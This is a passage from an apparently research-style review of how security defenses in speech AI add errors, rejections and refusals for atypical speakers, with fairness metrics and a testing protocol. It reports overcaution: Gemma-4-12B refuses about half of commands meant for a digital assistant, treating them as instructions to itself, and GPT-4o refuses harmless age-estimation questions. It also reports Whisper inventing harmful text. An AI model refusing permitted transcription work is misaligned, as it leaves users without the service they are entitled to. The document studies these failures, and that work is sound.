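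One of the models, Gemma-4-12B, refused to transcribe 2.4% of recordings without the details and about 24% with them. With the details, it refused to transcribe 52% of commands meant for a digital assistant. It treated the recorded command as an instruction to itself and replied that it couldn't fulfill the request.

The same recordings rarely led to refusals without the clinical details, so the voices alone don't explain these refusals, which also had little to do with harmful content. The form of the prompt may matter more than the diagnosis. When the researchers replaced the clinical details with unrelated text of the same length on two other models, transcription worsened almost as much as it had with the clinical details. They don't report this control for Gemma-4-12B's refusals.

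The practical risk is still specific to these speakers, because nobody would tell an assistant that a typical speaker has a speech disorder. A developer who mentions a user's disorder to get better transcripts could make the assistant refuse half of that person's commands, and a test on typical speech would miss the problem. The 2.4% refusal rate without clinical details is hard to interpret because the study has no typical speakers for comparison.

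### Children

Real recordings of children led to high refusal rates, but the questions were about the speaker's age. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a speaker was over 13, whether they were over 18, and how old they were. On short scripted clips from 28 children aged 5 to 10, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview refused 94% of the over-13 questions and 81% of the requests to estimate an age.

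The researchers report that the same model refused almost nothing on a second collection, of classroom recordings from older children. But their error rates imply that it gave no usable answer to about 65% of the over-13 questions on that collection's six-second clips. Some of these may have been technical failures rather than refusals. The collections also differ in the children's ages, what they said and the recording conditions, so the high refusal rate on the first can't be attributed to younger voices.

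A refusal may also come from a fault unrelated to the child. The model's successor, gpt-audio, refused all the over-13 and over-18 questions about the first collection. When asked to estimate an age, it sometimes requested the clip the researchers had already sent, so the recordings may never have reached it. In an early run with Gemini, faulty software turned the audio into unreadable text, and the model refused to estimate an age for 17% of clips. After the researchers fixed the fault, it refused none.

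An earlier study, *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), found that GPT-4o declined to classify speakers by age and refused to count how many people were talking. Its refusal rate for speaker verification also varied greatly between datasets, which the researchers suspect was due to the wording of the instructions or the quality of the audio. If audio quality is the reason, people with poor microphones or noisy surroundings could get more refusals even if the model isn't biased against their voices.

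Equal refusal rates aren't always the right goal for children. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) counts a model as unsafe when it overlooks signs that the speaker is a child and gives an answer suitable only for adults. A model that ignored the voice would treat all speakers alike and still make this mistake. For children, researchers would need to separate refusals that protect the child from those that block a harmless request, such as help with homework.

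## What does a failed request cost the speaker, and who answers for it?

A failed request can waste a few seconds of a speaker's time, shut them out of voice systems altogether, or put a false sentence in their medical record. The worst harm probably comes from mistakes the speaker never sees. From December 2027 at the earliest, European law will require the makers of high-risk systems to defend them against attacks and to look for bias. It doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how much a defense harms each group of speakers.

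### Open failures and silent ones

When a filter rejects a command or an assistant refuses to answer a question, the speaker usually knows. She can repeat herself, type, or ask a person for help, which takes time and can be embarrassing in front of other people. If a bank's detector mistakes her voice for a clone, she could lose access to her account until she proves her identity some other way.

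A wrong transcript doesn't alert the speaker to the error. A patient may never read the note that software wrote about her appointment, and a job applicant may never see the transcript a program used to score his interview. They can't correct mistakes they don't know about, and whoever reads the text later may not have heard the speech.

Readers can often correct an ordinary recognition error. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "orchestra violence", which most people would recognize as "orchestra violins". A fluent sentence that the software made up gives the reader no such clue.

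A filter that blocks doubtful audio replaces some silent errors with open rejections, which is probably better for a medical note. A purifier that damages speech adds silent errors. Two defenses that cause the same number of failures could therefore do very different amounts of harm.

### Repeating, adapting and giving up

In a survey reported in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026), about 42% of people who stutter said they used no voice-based AI tools. Those who did use them often called mainstream assistants such as Siri "not very accessible" or "not at all accessible". A recurring complaint was that assistants stop listening during blocks, repetitions or long pauses. The resulting frustration and anxiety led many to avoid these tools. Stuttering can't account for the whole 42%, though, because some fluent people don't use them either.

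A developer can easily miss this loss, because someone who has given up leaves no failed requests in the logs. Surveys of users can miss it too. When Mei and colleagues surveyed seven people with aphasia, five said speech recognition worked moderately well for them, one very well and one not well at all. But all seven still used it, so the survey didn't include anyone who had stopped.

People who keep using voice systems often change how they speak. *Cripping AI* (2026), which draws on research with people who stutter, notes that a speaker can sound fluent by replacing every word they block on. Replacing words works less well with a voice assistant, because someone who blocks on "Maria" has no synonym for her name when asking the assistant to call her.

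Earlier research with Black Americans describes similar effort. *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) recounts a study by Cunningham and colleagues in which participants spoke of the "invisible labor" of adapting their speech to be understood. In a 2022 study by Harrington and colleagues, older Black adults struggled to phrase health questions so that voice assistants could understand them, and felt frustrated and inadequate. They found the effort similar to code-switching, or changing one's dialect to suit the listener. According to *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), expecting this trouble made them more reluctant to use assistants for health information.

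Some researchers now ask directly about these burdens, which word error rate does not measure. The questionnaire in *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a study of people in Atlanta, Tucson, Miami Beach and the Gulf Coast, covered the physical effort of speaking clearly enough and feeling self-conscious about one's speech. In Atlanta, it also covered repeating oneself over and over and having to finish a task by hand.

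These studies concern ordinary failures, not security defenses. A defense that adds errors or rejections would presumably add to the same burdens, and could lead some people who now adapt to give up.

### Invented text

The best-documented silent error is text that a recognizer makes up. Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper on interviews with 437 people, with and without aphasia. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tends to change from one run to the next, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the person had said, and checked these by hand.

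They confirmed invented text in 187 segments. It appeared in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. The gap was slightly larger, 1.8% versus 1.1%, when they matched the groups on characteristics such as age, education and hearing. The true rates are probably higher, because the method misses invented text that appears in both runs.

About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a false detail about someone's health or family, or a website link. When one participant described a boy with an umbrella, Whisper added a passage about a "terror knife" and killing a number of people. Mei and colleagues quote another example, in which a speaker recalled a viral illness and Whisper added that they had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics".

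Rates this low barely change the word error rate, but they add up over a long conversation. If inventions occurred independently, the chance of at least one harmful invention in 100 segments would have been more than one in three.

Long pauses seem to be part of the cause. Whisper invented text more often in recordings with more silence, and on average, 41% of each recording from people with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for people without aphasia.

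When the researchers retested the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. Nine of those came from people with aphasia and three from the comparison group. The update may have helped typical speakers more, but with numbers this small, the difference could be chance.

The follow-up by Mei and colleagues found a much wider gap. Of the 56 inventions they confirmed in Whisper's transcripts from October 2023, 53 came from people with aphasia. That is about 1.2% of those speakers' recordings and 0.2% of the comparison group's, though the researchers checked only some of the transcripts by hand. After they accounted for pauses, background noise and other differences, the odds of an invention were still about 4.5 times as high for speakers with aphasia, so silence can't fully explain the gap.

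The researchers also edited some recordings, for example by adding seconds of silence at the end. Whisper then invented text in 85 recordings from people with aphasia and 65 from the comparison group. This is further evidence that changing a recording can cause Whisper to invent text, although the edits weren't a defense.

Neither study found invented text in transcripts from the five competing services. The first study's comparison favored the competitors, since the researchers had chosen the 187 segments because Whisper had failed on them. Invented text doesn't seem inevitable even for Whisper. A modified version in *CrisperWhisper* (2024) produced no harmful inventions on the problem recordings, though it repeated itself in ten. But the standard model still invents text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which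 Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech.

Hospitals already use this technology. Mei and colleagues cite a 2024 Associated Press report that a tool based on Whisper had transcribed more than seven million doctor visits. Aphasia often makes writing and typing harder too, so the people most likely to get invented text may also find it hardest to correct.

### Who gains and who loses?

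When the warehouse robot has a filter that blocks suspicious commands, the manufacturer avoids lawsuits, the employer avoids accidents, and people working nearby are safer even if they never speak to the robot. The worker with an Indian accent is safer too, but he spends more of his day repeating himself.

He could lose a substantial amount of time. With neural rejection, the largest accent gap that Richards and colleagues found was about 27 percentage points. If he gives 300 commands per shift, that gap means 81 extra rejections. At ten seconds each, he loses 13.5 minutes, nearly 3% of an eight-hour shift, even if each repeat works the first time. If his employer pays or ranks workers by output, he bears that loss himself, unless the company absorbs it by adjusting his targets.

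The argument that this is unfair has four premises:

1. Everyone who relies on the system or works near it shares the benefit of the defense.
2. The extra errors and rejections fall mostly on a few groups of speakers.
3. Those speakers didn't create the risk. Attackers did, and the developer chose which voices to train and test on.
4. People who benefit from a protection shouldn't leave its cost to a few who did nothing to make it necessary, if they can reduce or share that cost at a reasonable price.

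If all four are true, whoever runs the system owes it to these speakers to reduce their loss or compensate them, for example with another reliable way to give commands. That doesn't mean the operator should remove the defense. Airport metal detectors stop people with metal implants more often, and few would call for abolishing the detectors, but those travelers can reasonably expect a quick alternative check.

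The argument depends most on whether the losses are concentrated. The evidence that they are is fairly good for some rejection filters but very thin for safety refusals.

An unprotected system might harm atypical speakers more than a defended one. In Parekh's test, for example, attacks added the fewest errors for American accents. That risk justifies a defense only where attacks are common or very harmful, and even there it doesn't justify choosing one that burdens these speakers more than an equally strong alternative would.

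Another reply is that a manufacturer could close the gap by rejecting more commands from typical speakers, which would not help the worker with the Indian accent. This is a good objection to making equal error rates the goal, but the aim here is to reduce the loss for the people who lose most. Rejecting more typical speakers might help indirectly, because companies probably fix a problem sooner when every customer has it, but that hardly justifies causing the problem on purpose.

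A company might also say that dissatisfied speakers are free to stop using the product. That is reasonable for a device that plays music at home, but warehouse workers, patients and job applicants usually don't choose the software they use.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act can require a developer to add a defense. In the European Commission's text, *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree, with security measures that address adversarial examples "where appropriate". The provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, but Article 15 doesn't require a breakdown by group.

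Bias comes under a separate article. The Commission's text of *Article 10* requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. The data must suit the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. Testing on representative data could show that a defense harms some speakers more than others, but only if the provider tests with the defense switched on and compares the groups, which neither article explicitly requires.

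Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings in Article 15 and hope to inform the technical standards that will fill in the details. The delay in preparing those standards is one reason the duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Most household assistants and dictation programs aren't high-risk, so the duties won't apply to them at all.

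Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a provider who later adds a major defense might bring an old system under the full rules.

The warehouse robot falls under different rules. The regulation moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, and the Commission must add corresponding safety requirements to the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. The regulation also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only convenience or user assistance. A filter meant to prevent injuries could still count as a safety component, while the voice control it protects might not.

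The same regulation makes it easier to check for bias. Providers and deployers (the organizations that use a system) may process sensitive personal data, such as health information, when strictly necessary to detect or correct certain biases. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be good enough. That condition is probably easy to meet for atypical speech, since Whisper made far fewer errors on synthetic children's voices than on real ones. But the regulation explicitly doesn't require anyone to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk.

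### Accessibility and discrimination law

Accessibility law mainly gives people an alternative when a voice system fails them. The European Union's Accessibility Act, a 2019 directive, covers consumer products such as computers, phones and self-service terminals, and services such as banking. A covered product that uses speech must offer an alternative to vocal input, and one that identifies people by their voice or other biometrics must offer another method. Products must also give users enough time to respond and make that time flexible, which is directly relevant to assistants that cut people off. Banks must provide identification and security methods that people with disabilities can use.

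None of this requires the recognizer itself to understand dysarthric speech. An alternative such as typing may be of little use to someone who also has limited control of their hands. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out in *EU AI Act* that high-risk AI systems will also have to meet the EU's accessibility requirements.

Sargeant and colleagues argue that an uncertainty threshold can have discriminatory effects under Britain's Equality Act 2010 even when it is the same for everyone. When a system withholds uncertain predictions, some people get a quick decision with AI assistance while others wait for a manual one. They consider this a legal disadvantage whatever the final decision. A bank that sends suspicious-sounding callers to a slower identity check would create a similar division.

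In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act protects people from unfair evaluation because of a disability. Koenecke and colleagues argue that an employer could violate it by using biased speech recognition to assess job interviews. A New York City law requires fairness audits of hiring software.

A deployer in Britain can defend a rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage by showing that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and security would probably count as one. To show that a voice filter is proportionate, the deployer would probably need to know how many genuine speakers it rejects, which groups they belong to, and whether a less harmful filter would stop as many attacks.

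## How should the trade-off be measured across groups?

The best measure compares how much a defense changes each group's error rate on the same recordings. Many fairness studies report ratios of error rates between groups, but these can improve even when a defense adds the most errors for speakers who already had the most. A full test also has to count rejections and refusals, repeat the comparison under attack, and include more atypical speakers than most datasets contain.

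### Cost and protection

Let $E_g$ be group $g$'s error rate without the defense and $E_g^D$ its rate with the defense, both with no attack. The cost of the defense to that group is

$$C_g = E_g^D - E_g$$

If $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the changes in error rate that a defense causes for groups A and B, the difference in its effect on the two groups is $C_B - C_A$, which statisticians call a difference-in-differences. Subtracting each group's starting error rate excludes any gap between the groups that the recognizer already had.

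Protection is the reverse. Let $\tilde{E}_g$ be the group's error rate when someone attacks the undefended system, and $\tilde{E}_g^D$ the rate when someone attacks the defended one. The group's protection is then

$$P_g = \tilde{E}_g - \tilde{E}_g^D$$

and $P_A - P_B$ shows how much more protection group A gets. If the attacker wants a particular command, the error rate should be the share of recordings on which the attack produces that command.

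In *AequeVox*, Rajan, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2021) used a measure like this for ordinary distortions. They altered recordings in eight ways, such as adding noise or dropping short pieces, and called a recognizer unfair if one group's errors rose more than another's by a chosen margin. To avoid transcribing the speech by hand, they counted the words on which two recognizers disagreed. This is risky for testing a purifier, because the method counts no error if the purifier leads both recognizers to the same wrong word.

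Shah and colleagues also subtract a recognizer's WER on clean speech from its WER in difficult conditions. When they add the noise or the attack themselves, both figures come from the same recordings. But for recordings of real dinner parties and meetings, they subtract the WER on audiobooks, so the difference also reflects changes in speakers and topics.

### One defense, several answers

Suppose a defense raises the WER from 5% to 7% for group A and from 20% to 26% for group B. The increases are 2 and 6 points, so the gap between the groups grows by 4 points, from 15 to 19. However, the max/min ratio falls from 4.0 to 3.7.

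Speakers may care more about getting a whole command right than about individual word errors. If word errors are independent, the share of ten-word commands with no mistakes falls from 60% to 48% for group A and from 11% to 5% for group B. The table shows which group loses more by each measure.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added WER | 2 points | 6 points | B |
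| Relative increase in WER | 40% | 30% | A |
| Correct commands lost per 100 tries | 11.5 | 5.8 | A |
| Share of earlier successes lost | 19% | 54% | B |
| Average tries per correct command | 1.7 to 2.1 | 9.3 to 20.3 | B |

Added WER suits dictation because it measures how many more words a person has to correct. Here that is 20 more per thousand for group A and 60 for group B. When someone can make a request only once, the number of correct commands lost matters more, and group A loses more of them because it started with more. When people can repeat themselves, the number of tries best measures the burden. The max/min ratio measures how unequal the error rates are, but not who lost more or whether anyone gained.

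Developers should choose the measure before they run the test. Otherwise they can easily pick whichever one makes the defense look fair.

The share of attacks at which a defense starts to reduce total errors also differs between groups. For group $g$, attacks have to make up more than this share of inputs:

$$q_g = \frac{C_g}{C_g + P_g}$$

If the defense removes 28 points of WER under attack for both groups, it breaks even when attacks make up 6.7% of inputs for group A and 17.6% for group B. If 10% of inputs were attacks, the defense would reduce overall errors for A and increase them for B. Counting attacker-chosen errors as worse than accidental ones would lower both break-even shares.

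### Low-accuracy parity

Ginjala and colleagues use the term "low-accuracy parity" for error rates that are similar because they are high for everyone. Their example is wav2vec 2.0, which had the smallest error ratio between ethnic groups, but its WER for Black speakers was about five times that of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B.

Simple algebra shows why a harmful defense can lower the ratio. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two groups' error rates, with $b$ the higher, and let the defense add $x$ and $y$ points to them. Then

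$$\frac{b+y}{a+x} < \frac{b}{a} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \frac{y}{x} < \frac{b}{a}$$

If group B starts with four times group A's error rate, the ratio falls unless the defense adds at least four times as many errors for B as for A. In the example, it added three times as many, so the ratio fell. The more unequal the error rates were before the defense, the more unequally the defense can add errors without raising the ratio.

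Very damaging changes also push the ratio toward 1, because a system can't get more words wrong than were spoken, except by inventing extra ones. That is why the ratios fell when Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30% of the audio, which raised Qwen3's average WER from 4.7% to 33.9%. The gap amplification ratio has the same weakness because it divides one max/min ratio by another.

### Published measures of bias

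Published bias measures can give conflicting results for the same change to a recognizer. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared four measures on Dutch speech. Each measure averages the groups' distances from a reference WER, expressed either in percentage points or relative to the reference. The reference is either the lowest WER of any group or the WER of the "norm" group, typical adults like those in the training data.

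In one experiment, researchers added variation to the speed and sound of a speech recognizer's training data. This change could affect groups unequally, though it is not a security defense. The table shows the results for five groups of people talking to a machine.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average WER of the five groups | 49.2% | 41.4% |
| Distance from the best group | 13.2 points | 18.7 points |
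| Distance from typical adults | 25.5 points | 21.5 points |
| Relative distance from the best group | 34% | 71% |
| Relative distance from typical adults | 108% | 108% |

Errors fell for all five groups, but bias rose on two measures, fell on one and stayed the same on another. Native teenagers, who already had the lowest error rate, improved the most, so the other groups fell further behind them. Reporting each group's change separately is much clearer. WER fell by 12.2 points for native teenagers, 10.3 for native children, 7.7 for non-native teenagers, 5.0 for non-native adults and 3.7 for older adults.

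Patel and colleagues recommend measuring each group relative to the best group. That may help in choosing a recognizer, but it is less suitable for evaluating a defense. The best group can change when developers switch the defense on, and a relative measure can hide harm just as the max/min ratio does. Using the same comparison group in every run avoids the first problem.

They also recommend reporting the median and the standard deviation. In most groups the median WER was below the mean, because a few recordings had very many errors. A defense that ruined one recording in ten might barely change the median, so developers should report the mean too.

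A statistical test can show whether two systems differ in fairness by more than chance. *FairLENS* (Wang, Cusick and colleagues, 2024) measured how far each group's WER was from a system's overall WER, then compared these paired distances between systems with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Developers could use the same test to compare a recognizer with and without a defense. But the test treats each group as one observation, so a two-sided test with five or fewer groups can't reach the usual 5% significance level. It also can't detect a defense that raises every group's WER by the same amount, because the distances don't change.

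### Regression and combined scores

A regression can separate the effect of belonging to a group from those of the speaker and the recording. In the model that Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, proposed, the number of errors in recording $j$ of speaker $i$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda_{ij}$, where

$$\log \lambda_{ij} = \log N_{ij} + \mu_{g(i)} + r_i + \theta^\top x_{ij}$$

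Here $N_{ij}$ is the number of words spoken, $\mu_{g(i)}$ is the effect of the speaker's group, and $r_i$ is a random effect for the individual speaker. The last term covers other factors, such as age or background noise. An analyst could add a term for the defense and another for how the defense's effect differs by group.

Because of the logarithm, that extra effect compares percentage changes in errors between groups. In the example, the defense multiplies errors by 1.4 for group A and 1.3 for group B, so the model would show a smaller effect on B even though B gains three times as many errors. Converting the model's predictions back into points of WER shows the larger increase for B.

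Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues (2025), in *ASR-FAIRBENCH*, use a model of this type for a public leaderboard of recognizers. They give each group a fairness score between 0 and 100:

$$100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{WER}_g - \text{WER}_{\min}}{\text{WER}_{\max} - \text{WER}_{\min}}\right)$$

The best group always gets 100 and the worst always gets 0, however far apart they are. In the example, groups A and B would get 100 and 0 both before and after the defense. If the gap is statistically significant, the leaderboard multiplies the weighted average of these scores by $p/0.05$, where $p$ is the p-value. A larger test usually gives a smaller p-value for the same gap, and therefore a lower score.

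The leaderboard's final score combines fairness with average WER. Whisper-medium ranks first overall with a WER of 6%, but the much smaller Whisper-tiny has a higher fairness score (65 versus 57) despite a WER of 24%. A leaderboard like this can draw attention to inequality, but its fairness score can't show how much accuracy each group loses because of a defense.

### Words, meaning and completed tasks

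WER penalizes harmless and serious errors equally. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) compared it with several other metrics, using four recognizers and five datasets that include dysarthric, aphasic and accented speech. One metric, EmbER, reduces the penalty when the wrong word is close in meaning to the right one. In their examples, transcribing "the store" as "this store" counts a tenth as much as transcribing "plastic snake" as "plastic snack". Another metric, SemDist, compares the meaning of whole sentences.

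They then found that speaker traits, recording conditions, the collection and the recognizer together explained 29% of the variation in EmbER but only 4% in WER. Metrics based on meaning may therefore reveal group differences that WER misses, though part of the 29% comes from the recognizers and collections, not the speakers.

For commands, whether the machine did what the speaker asked is a better measure than similarity of meaning, which can be misleading. "Left" and "right" appear in similar sentences, so software that learns meaning from context tends to treat them as similar in meaning, but a warehouse robot that confuses them goes the wrong way.

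Results also depend on how researchers clean up transcripts before scoring. Mei and colleagues found that Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's service on aphasic speech when they changed the text very little. When they removed fillers, word fragments and repetitions, Amazon's service did better. A purifier might remove some repetitions from stuttered speech, and those omissions would count as errors only if the scoring rules keep repetitions. Testers should set the rules in advance, preferably after asking the speakers what kind of transcript they want, and also report results under a second set of rules.

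### Counting rejections and refusals too

A filter can lower word error rate (WER) just by discarding difficult speech. Suppose a speaker gives 100 five-word commands, and the recognizer has a WER of 10% on half of them and 30% on the rest, for an average of 20%. If a filter rejects 40 of the 50 difficult commands and none of the others, WER on the accepted commands falls to about 13%. But if word errors are independent, the expected number of commands transcribed without error also falls, from about 38 to 31.

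| Outcome | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Commands transcribed correctly | 38 | 31 |
| Commands with a mistake | 62 | 29 |
| Commands rejected | 0 | 40 |
| WER on accepted commands | 20% | 13% |

The filter improves WER by a third, but seven fewer of the speaker's commands succeed. It prevents 33 mistakes and adds 40 rejections, so the speaker is still better off if a mistake is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a rejection.

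Every attempt should be assigned to one category, such as correct, wrong, rejected, refused or cut off, and counted in the total. The share of harmless requests that the system carries out correctly is then a fair overall measure. Separate counts are still needed because a silent mistake and an open rejection do different kinds of harm.

Researchers can also discard difficult speech by accident when they prepare a test. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) removed speakers with exceptionally high error rates and all recordings with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 dB. This made sense because they wanted to describe typical members of each group. In a test of a defense, the same steps would remove some of the people the defense is most likely to harm, including people in noisy places.

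### How many speakers?

Small differences in rejection rates take many recordings to detect. To tell a false rejection rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent recordings. For rates of 2% and 5%, that is about 585 per group.

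Recordings of the same person aren't independent, since a filter that rejects someone once is likely to reject them again. If each of $K$ speakers provides $m$ recordings, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same speaker, the recordings are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 recordings per speaker and a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 1,700 recordings from 85 people. More recordings per person help only up to a point, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $K/\rho$. For the eight dysarthric speakers in TORGO, that limit would be 80, far short of 585.

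Treating recordings from the same speaker as independent produces false findings. Liu and colleagues simulated two groups with identical true error rates, each with 5,000 recordings from 100 speakers. When speakers varied widely, an analysis that made this mistake found a significant difference 43% of the time. A regression with a random effect for each speaker did so about 5% of the time, as it should.

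The same thing happened with real speech. On LibriSpeech's easy test set, the simpler analysis found that a recognizer was significantly better on men. On the hard set, it found that the recognizer was significantly better on women. The sets have only 40 and 33 speakers, and neither difference was significant once the researchers accounted for individual speakers.

Evaluators should also average WER within each speaker before averaging across the group. Suppose one person in a group provides 900 recordings with a WER of 5%, and nine others provide ten each with a WER of 30%. The average over recordings is about 7%, while the average over speakers is 27.5%. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging over speakers.

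Detecting a 10-point gap in word error rate (WER) between two groups takes about 35 speakers per group if the standard deviation within each group is 15 points. Detecting a 4-point difference between the groups in how much a defense raises WER would take about 440 speakers in each of four sets if testers used different people with and without the defense. Testing the same recordings both ways removes most of the variation between speakers. If speakers' error rates with and without the defense had a correlation of 0.95, about 22 speakers per group would be enough. The real correlation depends on the defense, so a small pilot test should estimate it first.

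Resampling by speaker shows how uncertain $C_B - C_A$ is. The analyst draws speakers at random from each group, with replacement, keeps all of each person's recordings from both runs, and recalculates the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. With eight speakers in a group, the interval is unreliable because any given person is missing from about a third of the resamples, so it is better to publish each person's result.

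Even a very small group can provide evidence of harm. If a defense had no tendency to help or harm dysarthric speakers, the chance that results for all eight speakers in a test would change in the same direction would be below 1%. If all eight get worse results, that is good evidence that the defense harms speakers like them, though not that it harms them more than typical speakers.

A small test can show no failures even when the system sometimes fails. If a system refuses none of 100 independent harmless requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 3%.

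### Severity and overlapping groups

Results for dysarthric speakers should be reported separately by severity, because diffusion enhancers did the most harm to severe cases in the tests by de Groot and colleagues. An average would depend mostly on the mix of severities among the participants. Herron and colleagues suggest merging groups that are too small to analyze, but acknowledge that this hides differences within them. In tests of a defense, merging mild and severe cases would hide any difference in harm between them.

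When groups overlap, a difference caused by one trait can look like the effect of another. In Fair-Speech, men had about twice the WER of women, but the men were also more likely to be Black. When Herron and colleagues compared only men and women who matched on age, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic background, the gap was no longer significant. Subtracting each group's error rate before the defense was applied doesn't fully solve this. If speakers with one accent recorded themselves in noisier rooms, and the defense raises errors more on noisy recordings, the effect of noise would look like an effect of accent in the difference-in-differences.

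A group's average can also hide harm to a subgroup. In the same study, Whisper had its highest WER on a subgroup of Native Hawaiians, although it made far fewer errors on Native Hawaiians overall than on Black speakers. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) warns that gaps for the worst-served combinations of groups can widen even as average WER improves.

Testing every combination of speaker traits and noise level is impractical. Five accents, two genders, three age groups and three noise levels make 90 combinations, and 35 speakers in each would mean 3,150 people. FairLENS, an unusually large collection, has about 2,300. Developers could instead test a few combinations where harm seems likely, such as dysarthric speech in a noisy room. If they search many small groups for the worst one, they should check the result on new speakers, because some group will look bad by chance.

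A simple check is to split the typical speakers randomly into two halves and compare how much the defense worsens performance for each. The difference should be close to zero. If repeated splits often produce a difference as large as the one between typical and atypical speakers, the test is too small to show that the defense affects the two groups differently.

### Real and synthetic voices

Tests should use real speakers to measure how much harm a defense does. Rajan and colleagues argue that speech synthesizers can't reproduce all the ways speech reveals a person's origin, age and other characteristics. Whisper's results support this, since its error rate is much lower on synthetic children's voices than on real ones.

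Synthetic voices are more useful for finding causes. Herron and colleagues point out that a synthesizer can produce two recordings that differ in only one characteristic, such as pitch, which is almost impossible with real people. But a filter designed to detect synthetic speech would reject both recordings, regardless of pitch.

Test recordings should come from the setting where people will use the system. ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues found in *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn't a One-Size-Fits-All* that gaps between groups depend on the combination of model, data and task. A test on audiobooks therefore can't show that a defense is safe for clinical interviews.

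### A protocol

A developer could put all of this together as follows.

1. **Set the rules first.** Choose the groups, the main measure, the rules for cleaning up transcripts and the largest acceptable cost before seeing any results. Ask atypical speakers which failures matter most to them.
2. **Record the intended users.** Use real speech from the intended setting, keep the difficult recordings, and leave pauses and background noise in place. Use a pilot test to estimate how many speakers each group needs.
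3. **Run every recording through every setting.** Test the undefended system and each strength of the defense with the same version of the recognizer. Repeat the undefended run to see how much results vary by themselves, and repeat defenses that use random noise. The integrated measures of Richards and colleagues average over many thresholds, but a product uses only one.
4. **Adapt the attacks.** Shah and colleagues note that testers have to compute adversarial examples separately for each recognizer. The same applies to each defense setting, since an attacker may plan for the defense. Give the attack the same amount of computing time for every group, and make it try to get past any filter.
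5. **Publish results for each group.** For every setting, report correct, wrong, rejected and refused requests with and without the defense, along with the number of speakers. Give the cost, the protection and the differences between groups, with confidence intervals from resampling by speaker.
6. **Set a floor for the worst-served group.** For example, require that at least 90% of harmless commands succeed within two tries in every group. Accept a setting only if the lower end of each group's confidence interval is above the floor, so that a developer can't pass by testing too few people. Among the settings that pass and give enough protection, choose the one that costs the worst-served group least.

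Some groups will be below any reasonable floor even before the developer adds a defense. In the example, only 11% of Group B's ten-word commands succeed without one. For such a group, the test should instead limit how many of its successful commands the defense may cause to fail.

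## What lowers the cost, and who pays for that?

Training the recognizer on atypical speech is the remedy with the best evidence, but hardly anyone has tested it with a defense switched on. Developers can also apply the defense less often, adjust its thresholds, help the model use context, or give speakers another way to make a request. Some of these remedies require the company to spend computing time and collect data, while others take up speakers' time or weaken the protection.

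### Purifying only suspicious audio

A purifier can't damage speech that it never processes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses...*, applied this idea to software that clones a voice from a short recording. Their attacks altered the recording so that the software imitated someone else. A diffusion purifier cut the success rate of one attack from 99.5% to 0.4%, and of another from 100% to 2.3%. But it also made ordinary recordings sound less like the speaker, and each additional purification step made this worse. The researchers therefore added a detector and purified only the recordings it flagged.

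The detector caught 100% of altered recordings from the two attacks it was trained on. The researchers left other attacks for later work, and they give no false alarm rate for clean speech. They list a speaker-recognition error of 0.957% both with the purifier and with no defense, which would be right only if the detector never flagged a clean recording.

The remaining harm to each group depends on those false alarms. If the detector flags a share $f_g$ of group $g$'s harmless recordings, and purifying a flagged recording adds $D_g$ points of WER on average, the cost to the group is

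$$C_g = f_g D_g$$

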